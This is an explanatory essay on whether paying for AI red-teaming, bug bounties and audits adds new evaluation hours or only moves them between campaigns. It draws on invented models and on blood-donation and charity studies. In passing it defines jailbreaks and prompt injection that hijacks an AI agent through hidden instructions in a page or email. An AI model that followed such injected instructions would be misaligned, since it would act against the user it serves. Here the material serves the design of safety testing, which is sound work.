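# Do incentives for AI safety evaluation add effort, or only move it between campaigns?

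## Rewards for AI safety evaluation and what counts as a net gain

AI safety evaluation examines how an AI system can fail, how people could misuse it, and whether it acts against its developers' intentions. AI laboratories do much of this work themselves. They also pay outsiders to do it, as do governments and the companies that run red-teaming contests. Offering payment usually attracts more people to a campaign, but it may not increase the total amount of evaluation, because those people may have left another campaign or saved their time for the one that pays. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens in AI testing campaigns. The closest measurements come from blood donation, charity appeals and software security, and they only partly apply to AI.

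### The work, the people and the rewards

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. A red-teamer may look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. Another common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent follows them when it reads the page while doing a task for someone else. Fixed tests don't keep up with real attackers, who keep changing their methods. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents contests among human red-teamers as a way to address this problem.

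A bug bounty is a year-round offer to pay outsiders for each valid fault they find. A finding is valid if reviewers confirm it and it does not duplicate another report. Software firms have run bounties for ordinary security flaws for well over a decade. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks specific to AI, such as a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent in at least half of attempts (OpenAI, 2026). The programme does not cover jailbreaks, but OpenAI deals with some of them in occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

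In an audit, an outside organisation examines a developer's systems and safeguards under agreed terms, sometimes from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people to work within OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provides for six weeks on site.

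Volunteers, contest entrants, independent contractors and audit firm staff all evaluate AI safety, and one person can fill several of these roles in the same year. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. Because people can move so easily between formats, they can also shift their hours from one to another.

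A contest usually offers a prize pool, which the organiser divides among the best entrants. Four AI companies provided the $300,000 pool for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. Bounties pay per finding. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats a whole set of biosafety questions, to $50,000. Contractors earn an hourly fee. *AI Safety Red Teamer*, an advertisement from Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI laboratories, offers $70 to $84 an hour for remote work on the contractor's own schedule. Public credit costs the organiser little. OpenAI's published advisories name the person who reported a software flaw if that person asks. Contests can also lead to work, and Kahn writes that Gray Swan invites top performers to join its testing engagements for clients. These invitations reward effort in a public contest, but they can also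 take strong testers out of the next one.

A campaign is a bounded call for evaluation work, such as a contest, a bounty round or an audit. The target campaign is the one whose reward the organiser introduces or raises. A standing bounty has no end date, but one month of it can be counted as a campaign. Some programmes change from one kind to the other. OpenAI took applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) from 23 April to 22 June, then turned it into an ongoing private programme in July. Effort means hours spent on evaluation. The number of findings is an unreliable measure of effort, because an evaluator can find a serious problem in a lucky hour or find nothing in a week of hard work.

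### One campaign's turnout and everyone's total

An organiser can count its entrants, their findings and sometimes their hours, but it cannot readily see what they would have done otherwise. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company's vulnerability reward programmes paid over 700 researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024. Those totals do not show how many hours the researchers took away from bounties at other firms.

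Even with better records, it is hard to tell whether higher rewards add effort or only move it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal data to study a large rise in the company's bug bounty rewards in July 2024. Afterwards, a small group of new and unusually productive researchers joined, few of whom had come from Google's other programmes. The study could not determine whether they had come from other companies' programmes or were more skilled or harder-working than earlier newcomers, because Google has no record of what people do elsewhere. Organisers of AI red-teaming contests also lack this information about their participants.

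Whether an incentive adds effort or moves it from another campaign may hardly matter to a laboratory that wants to know the faults in its own model, since it gets the reports either way, but a public body has to care. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, requires officials to consider significant effects outside the organisation making the proposal. They must also compare every option with "business as usual", meaning what would happen if current arrangements continued. An older manual from England's housing agency, the HCA's *Additionality Guide* (2014), has separate headings for deadweight (what would have happened anyway), leakage (benefits that go to people outside the target group), displacement and substitution. The same deductions apply when a ministry funds a red-teaming prize.

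The AI industry as a whole is in a similar position, because its members draw on the same specialists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. The team has six members, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A month later OpenAI named METR as one of its own assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes two METR assessments at OpenAI, on alignment and on monitoring. If METR staffed the second commitment by taking people off the first, two laboratories would each have announced an audit while the industry gained less than two audits' worth of hours. METR may equally have hired more people. The announcements do not settle this, and finding out would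 require adding up the hours across both laboratories.

### The arithmetic of a net gain

Displacement is effort that the target campaign gains and other campaigns lose, at the same time or at another time. Displacement across time has its own name, time-shifting: people wait for a rewarded campaign, or do less after it. Net gain is the change in total effort over all the campaigns and periods that the reward could affect:

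net gain = change in the target campaign + change in concurrent campaigns + change before + change after

Each change is the number of hours people work with the reward minus the number they would have worked without it. The net share is the net gain divided by the target campaign's change. It is 1 if all the target campaign's extra hours are new and 0 if they all came from somewhere else.

Take an invented case in which four campaigns would each have attracted 250 hours of work. One of them then offers a reward.

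| Campaign | Hours without the reward | Hours with the reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target campaign | 250 | 400 | +150 |
| Concurrent campaign | 250 | 200 | −50 |
| Previous month's campaign | 250 | 240 | −10 |
| Next month's campaign | 250 | 210 | −40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

The organiser sees an apparent gain of 150 hours, but the net gain is 50 hours, a net share of one third. If the rewards total $15,000, each apparent hour costs $100 and each net hour costs $300 (the cost of an apparent hour divided by the net share). This difference can change the organiser's decision, because $100 an hour is only slightly more than Mercor's top contractor rate of $84, while $300 is more than three times that rate. A fair comparison would also adjust the contractor's hours for any other evaluation work they may have left to take the job, and would add any margin the agency charges.

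The loss in the month before the reward existed arises when people hear of a reward, or expect one, and hold back. OpenAI's bounties show how the terms of an offer affect this incentive to wait. When the company doubled its jailbreak reward in July 2026, testing of the older model, GPT-5.5, still had more than two weeks to run, so a tester who had withheld a discovery since June could earn twice as much for it. Waiting was risky, because the original terms promised the full sum only to the first person to succeed. In November OpenAI raised its bounties for ordinary security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the company applied the new rates to submissions still awaiting an award and paid the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Researchers who expect such treatment have less to gain by waiting.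 The same reform introduced a loyalty scheme with five tiers of bonus, which gives researchers a reason to keep working on OpenAI's products and so could draw hours away from concurrent programmes at other firms.

Changes outside the target campaign can also be gains. Gray Swan's new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and someone who learns the skills for a prize may later enter other contests. If enough people did so, the net share would rise above 1.

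The result depends heavily on the column of hours without the reward, and last month's turnout may be a poor estimate of those hours. Suppose a new model was about to launch and would have brought the target campaign 300 hours without the reward. The reward then added 100 hours to that campaign, but the other campaigns still lost 100 between them, so the net gain is zero.

The choice of which campaigns to include matters as much. An expert who spends an hour testing chatbots instead of looking for flaws in web browsers adds an hour to AI evaluation and takes one from software security. A body concerned only with AI would count that hour as new, but an appraiser following the *Green Book*, which covers society as a whole, would count it as moved.

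Economists often summarise the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in work supplied for each one per cent change in pay. If the reward in the example doubled the pay, the target campaign's elasticity would be 0.6, because its hours rose by 60 per cent. Total hours rose by only 5 per cent. An organiser who used 0.6 to predict the effect of every campaign doubling its pay would probably overestimate it, because part of the response came from paying more than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues point to this problem in their own estimates, since Google's was the only large bounty programme whose rewards rose in the months they studied. Their elasticities are also based on the number of bugs found, so they measure effort only indirectly.

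### Other effects that people mistake for displacement

Motivation crowding-out happens when an offer of pay makes people less willing to work unpaid. A volunteer who used to probe models out of curiosity may stop once other people earn money for it. Those hours are lost to evaluation altogether, whereas under displacement they move to the target campaign. The two can look identical in a table of turnout. In the example, the 40 hours missing from next month's campaign might belong to people who used up their free evenings on the contest, or to people who no longer want to work unpaid. The loss reduces the net gain in both cases, but wider spacing between campaigns would help only the first group.

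Displacement can at most cancel the target campaign's gain, because by definition it consists of hours that campaign received. If the net gain is below zero, people must also have withdrawn effort for some other reason, possibly crowding-out.

A reward can also redirect effort, so that the same people in the same campaign work the same hours but look for something else or write better reports. Wang and colleagues found signs of this at Google. After the rewards rose, experienced researchers supplied a larger share of the most serious bugs, while the evidence for an effect on the total number of bugs was weaker. They suggest that researchers shifted some of this attention from bugs of medium value. An organiser who saw only the serious findings might conclude that people were working longer hours, when they may only have shifted their existing effort to more serious bugs.

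### When moving effort is worth paying for

A reward can be worth offering even without a net gain in hours, if it moves effort to a campaign where an hour is worth more. Suppose that an hour in the target campaign is worth *w* times as much as an hour in the campaigns that lose effort. In the example, the reward adds 150 hours to the target campaign and removes 100 from the others, so its benefit, measured in hours of the other campaigns' work, is 150*w* − 100. If *w* is 2, the benefit is 200, four times the net gain of 50 hours. If *w* is one half, the benefit is −25, a loss despite the net gain in hours. If the other campaigns had lost all 150 hours, there would be no net gain, but the benefit would be 150*w* − 150, which is positive whenever *w* exceeds 1.

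Moving effort between campaigns can be a net gain, most clearly when it goes to a riskier system, for instance from testing a chatbot's manners to testing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It can also help to move effort to newer products. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's November reform set aside bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features, where an hour of testing may well be worth more than an hour on a product that testers have searched for years. Moving effort also helps when it comes from a campaign so crowded that most reports are duplicates.

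However, money does not reliably move effort in that direction. The company with the best-funded bounty may already have the best-tested models, and the system that loses testers may be the weaker one. Findings per hour are a poor guide to *w*. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, some open models were broken within minutes while better-defended ones took many hours, so an hour spent on a weak model produced more successes. But in the later contest that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones too, and the reverse did not hold. Moving an hour of testing to a harder target may therefore produce fewer findings, but they may be useful to more developers if the organiser shares them.

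## Models of when a reward adds hours and when it moves them

When a campaign raises its pay, whether the extra hours are new or taken from other campaigns depends on what was keeping people from working more. Red-teamers who have run out of ideas for breaking one chatbot still have time to test another system, but those who have run out of time can do more for one campaign only by doing less for another or by sleeping less. The model below combines these two limits. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

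### One person and several campaigns

Suppose that a person can work in *K* campaigns. Campaign *k* pays *w*ₖ per hour (a pay rate, unlike the earlier *w*, which was the relative worth of an hour), and the person gives it *h*ₖ hours. Their total over all campaigns is *H*. The work also has a cost to them, in the same units as pay:

cost = (a/2) × (sum of the squared hours in each campaign) + (b/2) × H²

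The part with *a* depends on the hours in each campaign separately. It stands for tedium, and for the growing difficulty of finding faults once the easy ones are gone. The part with *b* depends on total hours, and stands for tiredness and the other things the person could do with the time. Because the hours are squared, each further hour costs more than the last. The person works in each campaign until one more hour would cost as much as it pays:

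wₖ = a × hₖ + b × H

Adding up this condition over all the campaigns shows that *H* equals the sum of the pay rates divided by (a + Kb). If the target campaign raises its pay by one unit, total hours therefore rise by 1/(a + Kb). Pay in the other campaigns has not changed, so when *H* goes up, *h*ₖ must come down there, and each rival loses b/a times as many hours as the total gains. The target campaign gains the new hours plus everything its K − 1 rivals lose. Dividing the rise in the total by the rise in the target campaign gives:

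net share = a / (a + (K − 1)b)

Now let *a* and *b* both equal 1, and suppose two campaigns each pay 3. The person works one hour in each. If one campaign raises its pay to 4.5, the person works two hours there and half an hour in the other. Hours in the target campaign double, but total hours rise by only a quarter, from 2 to 2.5. The net share is one half.

If both campaigns had raised their pay to 4.5, the person would have worked an hour and a half in each. The 50 per cent rise in pay would then have brought 50 per cent more hours, compared with 100 per cent more for the campaign that raised its pay alone. Wang and colleagues noted this problem in their estimates from Google.

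Adding campaigns makes displacement larger and harder to see. The next table keeps *a* and *b* at 1 and shows what happens for each hour the target campaign gains.

| Number of campaigns | Hours lost by each rival | Hours lost by all rivals | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With 20 campaigns, nearly all of the target campaign's gain comes from the other campaigns, but no single rival loses more than three minutes for each hour gained. Normal variation in turnout would hide a loss that small, so an organiser that compared its figures with those of only one or two rivals would probably miss the displacement.

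The formula also shows which people are likely to add new hours. If *b* is zero, working more hours in total does not tire the person, and the net share is 1. If *b* is very large compared with *a*, the net share is close to 0. A hobbyist with free evenings and little patience for any one model is nearer the first case, and a professional tester with a full schedule is nearer the second. So the same prize could be good value among students but poor value among specialists.

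These results hold only while the person still works in every rival campaign. In the two-campaign example, the rival's hours reach zero when the target campaign pays 6, and any further hours are new. When the target pays 8, the person works four hours, all in the target campaign. The target has then gained three hours and the total has gained two, so the net share is now two thirds. A very large reward can look more efficient than a moderate one because the rival has no hours left to lose.

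The model predicts that as soon as one programme raises its pay, a red-teamer who divides their time between programmes will spend fewer hours on the others. If those hours held steady, that would suggest *b* is close to zero. A rise would contradict the model, because no positive values of *a* and *b* can produce one.

### Newcomers

The model describes someone who already takes part in every campaign, but a reward can also bring in people who took part in none. Before testing anything, a newcomer must spend time reading the rules, learning the tools and, in some programmes, passing vetting. Higher pay can make that time worthwhile for people who previously stayed out.

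Suppose ten regulars behave as in the two-campaign example, each adding an hour to the target campaign and taking half an hour from the rival, and five newcomers work two hours each. The target campaign gains 20 hours and the rival loses 5, so the newcomers raise the net share from 0.5 to 0.75. If each newcomer had given up after 12 minutes, the net share would have been about 0.55, even though a third of the participants would still have been new. A count of first-time entrants is therefore weak evidence of a net gain.

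Some newcomers may also have just left another platform, a possibility Wang and colleagues could not rule out at Google. Any hours they moved from that platform do not add to total effort.

### Waiting, resting and the lift-and-shift model

Campaigns in different months can also compete for people's time. If people recover fully by the end of each month, *b* links only the campaigns within that month. If they have a fixed number of weekends a year to spare, an October contest competes with one in March, and *K* has to include both.

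Testers can put off work until a contest only if they expect one, so a dip in effort before a surprise announcement must have some other cause. Effort can still fall after a surprise contest, because resting requires no foresight. A tester who holds back a finished jailbreak until the bounty rises delays the report without moving any hours of work.

The most developed model of these movements comes from research on charity. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) asked whether a fundraising appeal increases total giving (lift) or moves donations between charities and between periods (shift). Their model has two charities and two periods, and donors give because they enjoy it, which economists call warm glow. When a charity makes an appeal, each pound given to it becomes more satisfying, which works like a cut in the price of that satisfaction. The effect fades over time.

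Donations in the model depend on the total given over both periods (*D*), the fraction of it given in the first period (*τ*), and the fraction of each period's giving that goes to the appealing charity (*φ*₁ and *φ*₂). In the first period, the appealing charity receives D × τ × φ₁ and the other receives D × τ × (1 − φ₁). In the second period, 1 − τ replaces τ and φ₂ replaces φ₁. Lift is a rise in *D*, time-shifting is a change in *τ*, and movement between charities is a change in *φ*₁ or *φ*₂. An observer sees only the four resulting amounts, each of which can reflect all three kinds of change.

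The same equations can describe hours of testing. In an invented example, two campaigns would each receive 100 hours a month for two months without a reward. The reward raises the total from 400 to 450 hours, brings some work forward to the first month, and gives the target campaign a larger share of the hours in both months.

| | First month | Second month | Change over both months |
|---|---|---|---|
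| Target campaign | 145 | 110 | +55 |
| Other campaign | 105 | 90 | −5 |
| Total | 250 | 200 | +50 |

After one month the other campaign has gained five hours, so the reward appears to have helped both campaigns. The net share is 1.11 for that month but 0.91 over both months, because people did some of the other campaign's work early and then did less of it. Scharf and colleagues warned of this error in the 2017 version of their paper, noting that a study confined to the weeks just after an appeal would have overstated the lift.

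Scharf and colleagues used a one-period version of the model to show that growth at both charities does not prove that donors see them as complements either. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of warm glow, which measures how strongly total giving responds to an appeal, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily donors swap one charity for another. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means that donors treat the charities as substitutes. Suppose that the price elasticity is 2 in size and that each charity starts with half of all donations. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, an appeal that is 1 per cent stronger raises giving by 0.75 per cent at the appealing charity and 0.25 per cent at the other. If it is 3, giving rises by 1.5 per cent at the appealing charity and falls by 0.5 per cent at the other. Total giving rises by 0.5 per cent in both cases, and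 donors treat the charities as substitutes in both, but the other charity loses money only in the second.

Data from several months can show effects that data from a single period would miss. After major British appeals, giving to other charities rose at first and later fell below normal. The model can produce that pattern only if donors are willing to substitute both between charities and across time.

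If the model applies to red-teaming, a well-publicised contest could increase work on other campaigns for a few weeks and then reduce it. If the other campaigns lost hours immediately, movement between campaigns would have outweighed both the general enthusiasm and the work brought forward. If they gained hours and kept them, there would be no sign of time-shifting. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the model assumes that people can move money freely between periods. That is reasonable for donations a few weeks apart, but testers cannot use next month's free time now. Time-shifting is probably more limited for work than for gifts, especially among people with full-time jobs.

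### Contests that few people win

In the models so far, a person's pay depends only on their own hours. In a contest, it also depends on other people's hours, because each entrant's chance of a prize falls as more people enter. The same is true of bug bounties that pay only the first person to report a flaw. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study in *Management Science*, models such a bounty on a single flaw. Each searcher's chance of finding the flaw first equals their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a term for how hard the flaw is to find.

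In a simplified version of the model, without the difficulty term, newcomers displace some of the regulars' work inside one campaign. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and each hour costs an entrant $50. With five equal entrants, each does best by working 32 hours, for a total of 160. With ten, each works 18 hours, for a total of 180. The five newcomers add 90 hours, but the five regulars cut their own work by 70. Those 70 hours may go to other contests or to no evaluation. If they all go to other contests, evaluation as a whole gains 90 hours, although the organiser of this campaign sees a gain of only 20.

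People stop entering when the expected profit is less than the value of the time it takes to join. In this example, an entrant's expected profit is the prize divided by the square of the number of entrants, which is $400 with five people and $100 with ten. If joining takes $100 worth of time, an eleventh person stays out. Doubling the prize to $20,000 raises the number of entrants to 14 and the total to about 371 hours. The original ten contribute about 85 of the 191 extra hours, and the four new entrants contribute the rest. These figures are the target campaign's gain before subtracting any hours moved from other campaigns.

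*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* includes two groups that a count of rival campaigns would miss: people who would otherwise have attacked the system, and the firm's own security staff. A bounty can draw would-be attackers into reporting flaws instead, and few people would object to moving those hours. It also lets the firm delegate part of its staff's search for flaws to outsiders. If an AI laboratory cut its internal red-teaming after launching a prize, a calculation of the net gain should subtract the lost hours, just as it would subtract hours drawn from a rival contest. The study also finds that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the firm, and that in some circumstances the firm should lower the reward as participation grows.

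Contest theory predicts that experienced red-teamers reduce their hours, or go elsewhere, when they learn that a fixed prize has attracted a crowd. The prediction would be wrong if hours per entrant did not fall as entry grew. This might happen because the bounty model has one flaw and one winner, whereas many AI contests split a prize pool among several entrants, and testers can break an AI model in many ways. Some people also enter to learn from others or to be noticed by employers, and a larger crowd may attract them.

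### When pay hides good motives

In all these models, raising a campaign's pay never makes people less willing to work for it. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), explain how it could. They assume that people do good works because they care about the cause, want any reward on offer, and want others to think them generous and not greedy. Others have to infer these motives from behaviour.

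When the work is unpaid, a large contribution is good evidence that someone cares. Once there is a reward, the contributor may have done it for the money, and observers give them less credit. In the simplest case, where concern for the cause and desire for money are unrelated, the credit shrinks by the factor

1 / (1 + y²θ²)

where *y* is the reward and *θ* is the variation in people's desire for money relative to the variation in their concern for the cause. If *θ* is 1, a reward of 1 halves the credit and a reward of 2 cuts it to a fifth. People who mainly wanted to be seen as generous may then leave, while people who care more about money join. Headcount can stay the same even if many of the individuals have changed.

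Total contributions fall if the loss of credit outweighs the attraction of the money. One of Bénabou and Tirole's charts plots a case in which people care a great deal about appearing generous. The average contribution is 48 units with no reward, 41 with a reward of 5, about 43 with a reward of 10 and about 53 with a reward of 15. Any reward between roughly 2 and 13 produces a lower average contribution than no reward. If people also worry about looking greedy, even a tiny reward can reduce contributions. Whether a reward counts as tiny depends on the earnings a person gives up to take part. For someone who forgoes $500 of paid work, the risky payment is one close to $500, because it turns a sacrifice into a small profit.

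Publicity only partly solves the problem. More visibility usually encourages contributions, but it may also make observers suspect that people are working for praise. The model applies even without an audience, because people also judge their own motives by what they have done.

The theory predicts that a modest cash prize for red-teaming will drive away some of the people who used to report jailbreaks unpaid. They might stop altogether, which is crowding-out, or move to a campaign that still offers no money, where their work remains good evidence of their motives. If they move, the prize would raise a rival campaign's hours, whereas ordinary displacement lowers them. The prediction would fail if the same volunteers kept up their hours after a modest prize was introduced. But if they left even when nobody could see them, the theory could still explain it by their concern for self-image. This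 flexibility makes the theory hard to test with turnout figures alone.

Bénabou and Tirole's theory may also fit many red-teamers poorly. The contributors in it want a reputation for generosity, but many red-teamers may care more about a reputation for skill. Winning money in a hard contest is evidence of skill, so a prize could strengthen that motive. The theory is most relevant to people who test AI systems as a public service, and experiments on volunteers are a better guide to their behavior than to that of professional bounty hunters.

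### Paying for what an organiser can count

A reward can also move effort between tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and whatever else the tests leave out. Both can be right, because a teacher may work more hours in total and still spend fewer on the untested parts of the job.

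The earlier model can represent this if the two campaigns become two tasks, one that the organiser can count and one that people do only out of interest or duty. For each extra hour of counted work, the person does b/(a + b) fewer hours of the other kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward, in the case where the organiser can measure the counted task accurately, then becomes:

pay for a counted hour = value of a counted hour − value of an uncounted hour × b / (a + b)

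Suppose *a* and *b* both equal 1, a counted hour is worth 4 to the organiser, and an uncounted hour is worth 2. The best reward is then 3. If an uncounted hour is worth 8 instead, the best reward is zero, even though the counted work is valuable and easy to measure. Noisy measurement lowers the best reward further when workers dislike risk. If the tasks help each other, the organiser should pay more for the counted one. For example, a red-teamer who writes up one attack carefully may find the next one more easily.

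In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, a bonus for speed does harm even when the builder does not mind risk. They assume that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the client wishes. An AI audit is more like this job than a bounty is, since much of its value lies in how thoroughly the auditors searched, including where they found nothing.

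Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence, where franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. They argue that managers with strong incentives would neglect parts of the business that are hard to value. The pattern fits the theory, although franchise holders and managers may differ in other ways.

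The theory predicts that a red-teamer paid per confirmed jailbreak will find more jailbreaks but do less of everything else, including recording failed attacks, testing for problems that take weeks to confirm, and helping other testers. The shift from medium-value to serious bugs that Wang and colleagues suspected at Google is consistent with this prediction. If this other work held steady or grew after a rise in pay per finding, the two kinds of work would not be competing for the person's time.

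Organisers have other ways to protect work that the reward doesn't count. They can give it to different people, so that contest entrants look for jailbreaks while a contracted team checks coverage. They can also restrict outside jobs, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend most strongly where performance is hard to measure. But an exclusivity clause in an audit contract keeps hours in the audit by keeping them out of other campaigns, so it can improve the audit without adding to total hours.

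## Blood drives and charity appeals, where shifts between campaigns were measured

Researchers can check whether incentives move blood donors from one drive to another, which organisers of AI testing campaigns cannot do for their own participants. The American Red Cross holds thousands of blood drives, each at a known place and date, and offers a gift at some but not others. If turnout is high at a drive with a gift, researchers can check whether it fell at drives nearby or close in date.

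The American Red Cross still uses rewards in this way. In March 2026 it offered a sweatshirt from the television series *Doc* to people who came to give blood at participating sites. The offer ran from 8 to 14 March at its donation centres, and on selected dates that month at community drives. Someone who had planned to visit a centre on 6 March could get the sweatshirt by waiting two days, and someone whose local drive was not taking part could go to another one.

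### Losses at neighbouring drives

*Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) combined data from nearly 14,000 Red Cross drives with a field experiment and found that rewards increased donations, and that more valuable rewards increased them further. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Blood drives do better with incentives, says UTM professor* reports an increase of 15 to 20 per cent for drives that offered items such as T-shirts, jackets, coupons and gift cards.

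A substantial share of that rise came from donors who left neighbouring drives without rewards. Turnout fell at drives held nearby at around the same time, especially if they offered no rewards. More valuable rewards also drew more donors away from these drives. Lacetera and colleagues still concluded that rewards encourage people to give blood, but that anyone who ignores displacement may overestimate the effect.

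The regressions in Lacetera and colleagues' web appendix compare drives at the same host and location, adjusting for the weather, the length of the drive, the time of year, the day of the week and the Red Cross representative responsible. Simply comparing drives with and without gifts would have been unreliable because an enthusiastic employer, for instance, might both supply gifts and press its staff to donate. A separate analysis covers only hosts that never supplied a reward of their own.

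The displacement estimates use a count of the potential substitutes for each drive. The displacement regressions in the appendix leave out drives from the first 56 days and last 30 days of the data, but still count them as potential substitutes for other drives. American donors must wait 56 days between whole-blood donations. These cutoffs suggest that a drive's potential substitutes include those held in the eight weeks before it, when a donation would have made someone ineligible, and in the month after it.

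Since the gain and the displacement both grow with the reward's value, a more generous gift could have a higher or lower net share. Suppose a T-shirt brings a drive 10 extra donors, four of them from other drives, and a jacket brings 20. If eight of the 20 come from other drives, both gifts have a net share of 0.6. If 12 do, the jacket's net share is 0.4, and it adds only two more net donations than the T-shirt.

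If red-teamers behave like these donors, campaigns that pay nothing, such as volunteer university projects, will lose the most participants when a laboratory announces a prize. Comparing turnout at two well-funded contests would miss most of that loss.

### The cost of an extra donation

Suppose that everyone who gives blood at a rewarded drive receives the gift, including those who would have come anyway. If turnout rises by a fraction *r* and the net share is *s*, then:

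gifts handed out per net donation = (1 + r) / (r × s)

The table applies this formula to the 15 to 20 per cent rise, with a range of invented net shares.

| Net share | Gifts per net donation if turnout rises 15% | Gifts per net donation if turnout rises 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 10.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 30.7 | 24 |

Even if none of the extra donors came from other drives, a 20 per cent rise in donations means that five of every six gifts go to people who would have donated at that drive without one. If half of the extra donors did come from other drives, offering a $5 T-shirt costs the Red Cross $60 per net donation, 12 times the price of the shirt. That may still be a good price for a unit of blood.

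The same thing happens when a bug bounty raises its rates. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 each for 10 valid findings a month, then doubles the rate and receives 12. Its monthly bill rises from $10,000 to $24,000, so the two extra findings cost $7,000 each. If one of them would otherwise have gone to another firm's programme, the higher rate has added only one finding overall, at a cost of $14,000. A contest with a fixed prize pool avoids this increase because the pool stays the same however many people enter.

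### The gift-card experiment

Turnout figures can show that a neighbouring drive lost donors, but they cannot be used to track individual donors across sites or months. *Rewarding Volunteers* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2014) reports an experiment with the Red Cross that did track them, involving nearly 100,000 people. Some were offered a $5, $10 or $15 gift card for giving blood. The researchers examined where and when people donated, and whether the offer affected anyone who had not received it.

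People offered a gift card were more likely to donate, and cards worth more had larger effects. Some of these people switched to the sites that gave out the cards. The offer also changed when people donated in the short term, and donations dipped after it ended, but *Rewarding Volunteers* reports no long-term effect. After the Red Cross told some people about the cards, others whom it had not told also became more likely to donate.

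*Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, notes that an estimate of the total effect will be too large if it ignores donors moving between sites, and too small if it ignores the spillover from people getting others to donate.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the Red Cross tells one group of 1,000 people about a gift card but not a second group of 1,000. Without the offer, each group would have made 50 donations. With the offer, the first group makes 80 donations at the rewarded sites, and the second group, who heard about it from friends, makes 60.

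| Method | Estimated extra donations |
|---|---|
| Compare the two groups (80 − 60) | 20 |
| Compare each group with what it would have done (30 + 10) | 40 |
| Subtract 12 donations moved from other sites and 8 moved from later weeks | 20 |

Comparing the two groups gives the right answer only because the errors happen to cancel out. Subtracting only the 20 moved donations from that result would suggest that the cards had achieved nothing, while adjusting only for word of mouth would give twice the true gain.

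A laboratory that invited a random half of its registered testers to a paid contest would have the same difficulty if the invited testers told the others. It would need a comparison group that could not hear about the contest, or at least the turnout from a similar period without one.

### What happened after the rewards ended

Part of the dip among blood donors probably comes from the required wait between donations. Someone who gives blood for a gift card in September cannot give again at the October drive they had planned to attend, even if they are willing. Their donation has moved from October to September, so it counts as time-shifting. A September donation from someone who would not otherwise have given blood in those weeks is a net gain.

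Surprise rewards help to separate time-shifting, where people move a donation to get a reward, from crowding-out, where the reward weakens their own motivation to donate. A person who learns about a gift only on arrival cannot have changed their plans to get it. Lacetera and colleagues found that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none, and suggested that the surprise had weakened some donors' own motivation. If this is right, a dip after a paid campaign can include donations that people no longer want to make as well as donations that moved into the campaign.

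Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes a later review in *Science* by the same three economists, covering 19 kinds of reward. All but one, a free cholesterol test, increased donations, and the economists found no effects on donations after the rewards ended. A dip of a few weeks could easily disappear over a longer period, but the surprise result is harder to reconcile with the review, and it is not enough on its own to justify expecting the same reaction among red-teamers.

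A long-running incentive may even leave people more active. Lacetera and Macis (2012) studied an Italian law that gives blood donors paid leave from work in *Time for Blood*. Donors continued to give more often after they lost eligibility for the leave. Years of regular donation may have become a habit, which a single gift card would be unlikely to create. Other explanations are possible. For example, someone who loses eligibility by leaving a job may also have more free time.

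If paid testing forms habits in the same way, the hours people work after a reward ends count toward the net gain, and the net share could exceed 1. A standing bounty or a year of paid contests would be more likely to form such habits than one weekend's prize.

### Charity appeals and the timing of gifts

Large charity appeals follow a different pattern. Scharf and colleagues tracked donations to the charity making the appeal and to other charities, both during the appeal and afterwards. Major appeals increased giving to the charity that made them, and donors did not give it less later to compensate. Other charities also received more at first but less later, because donors had given them money earlier than they otherwise would have.

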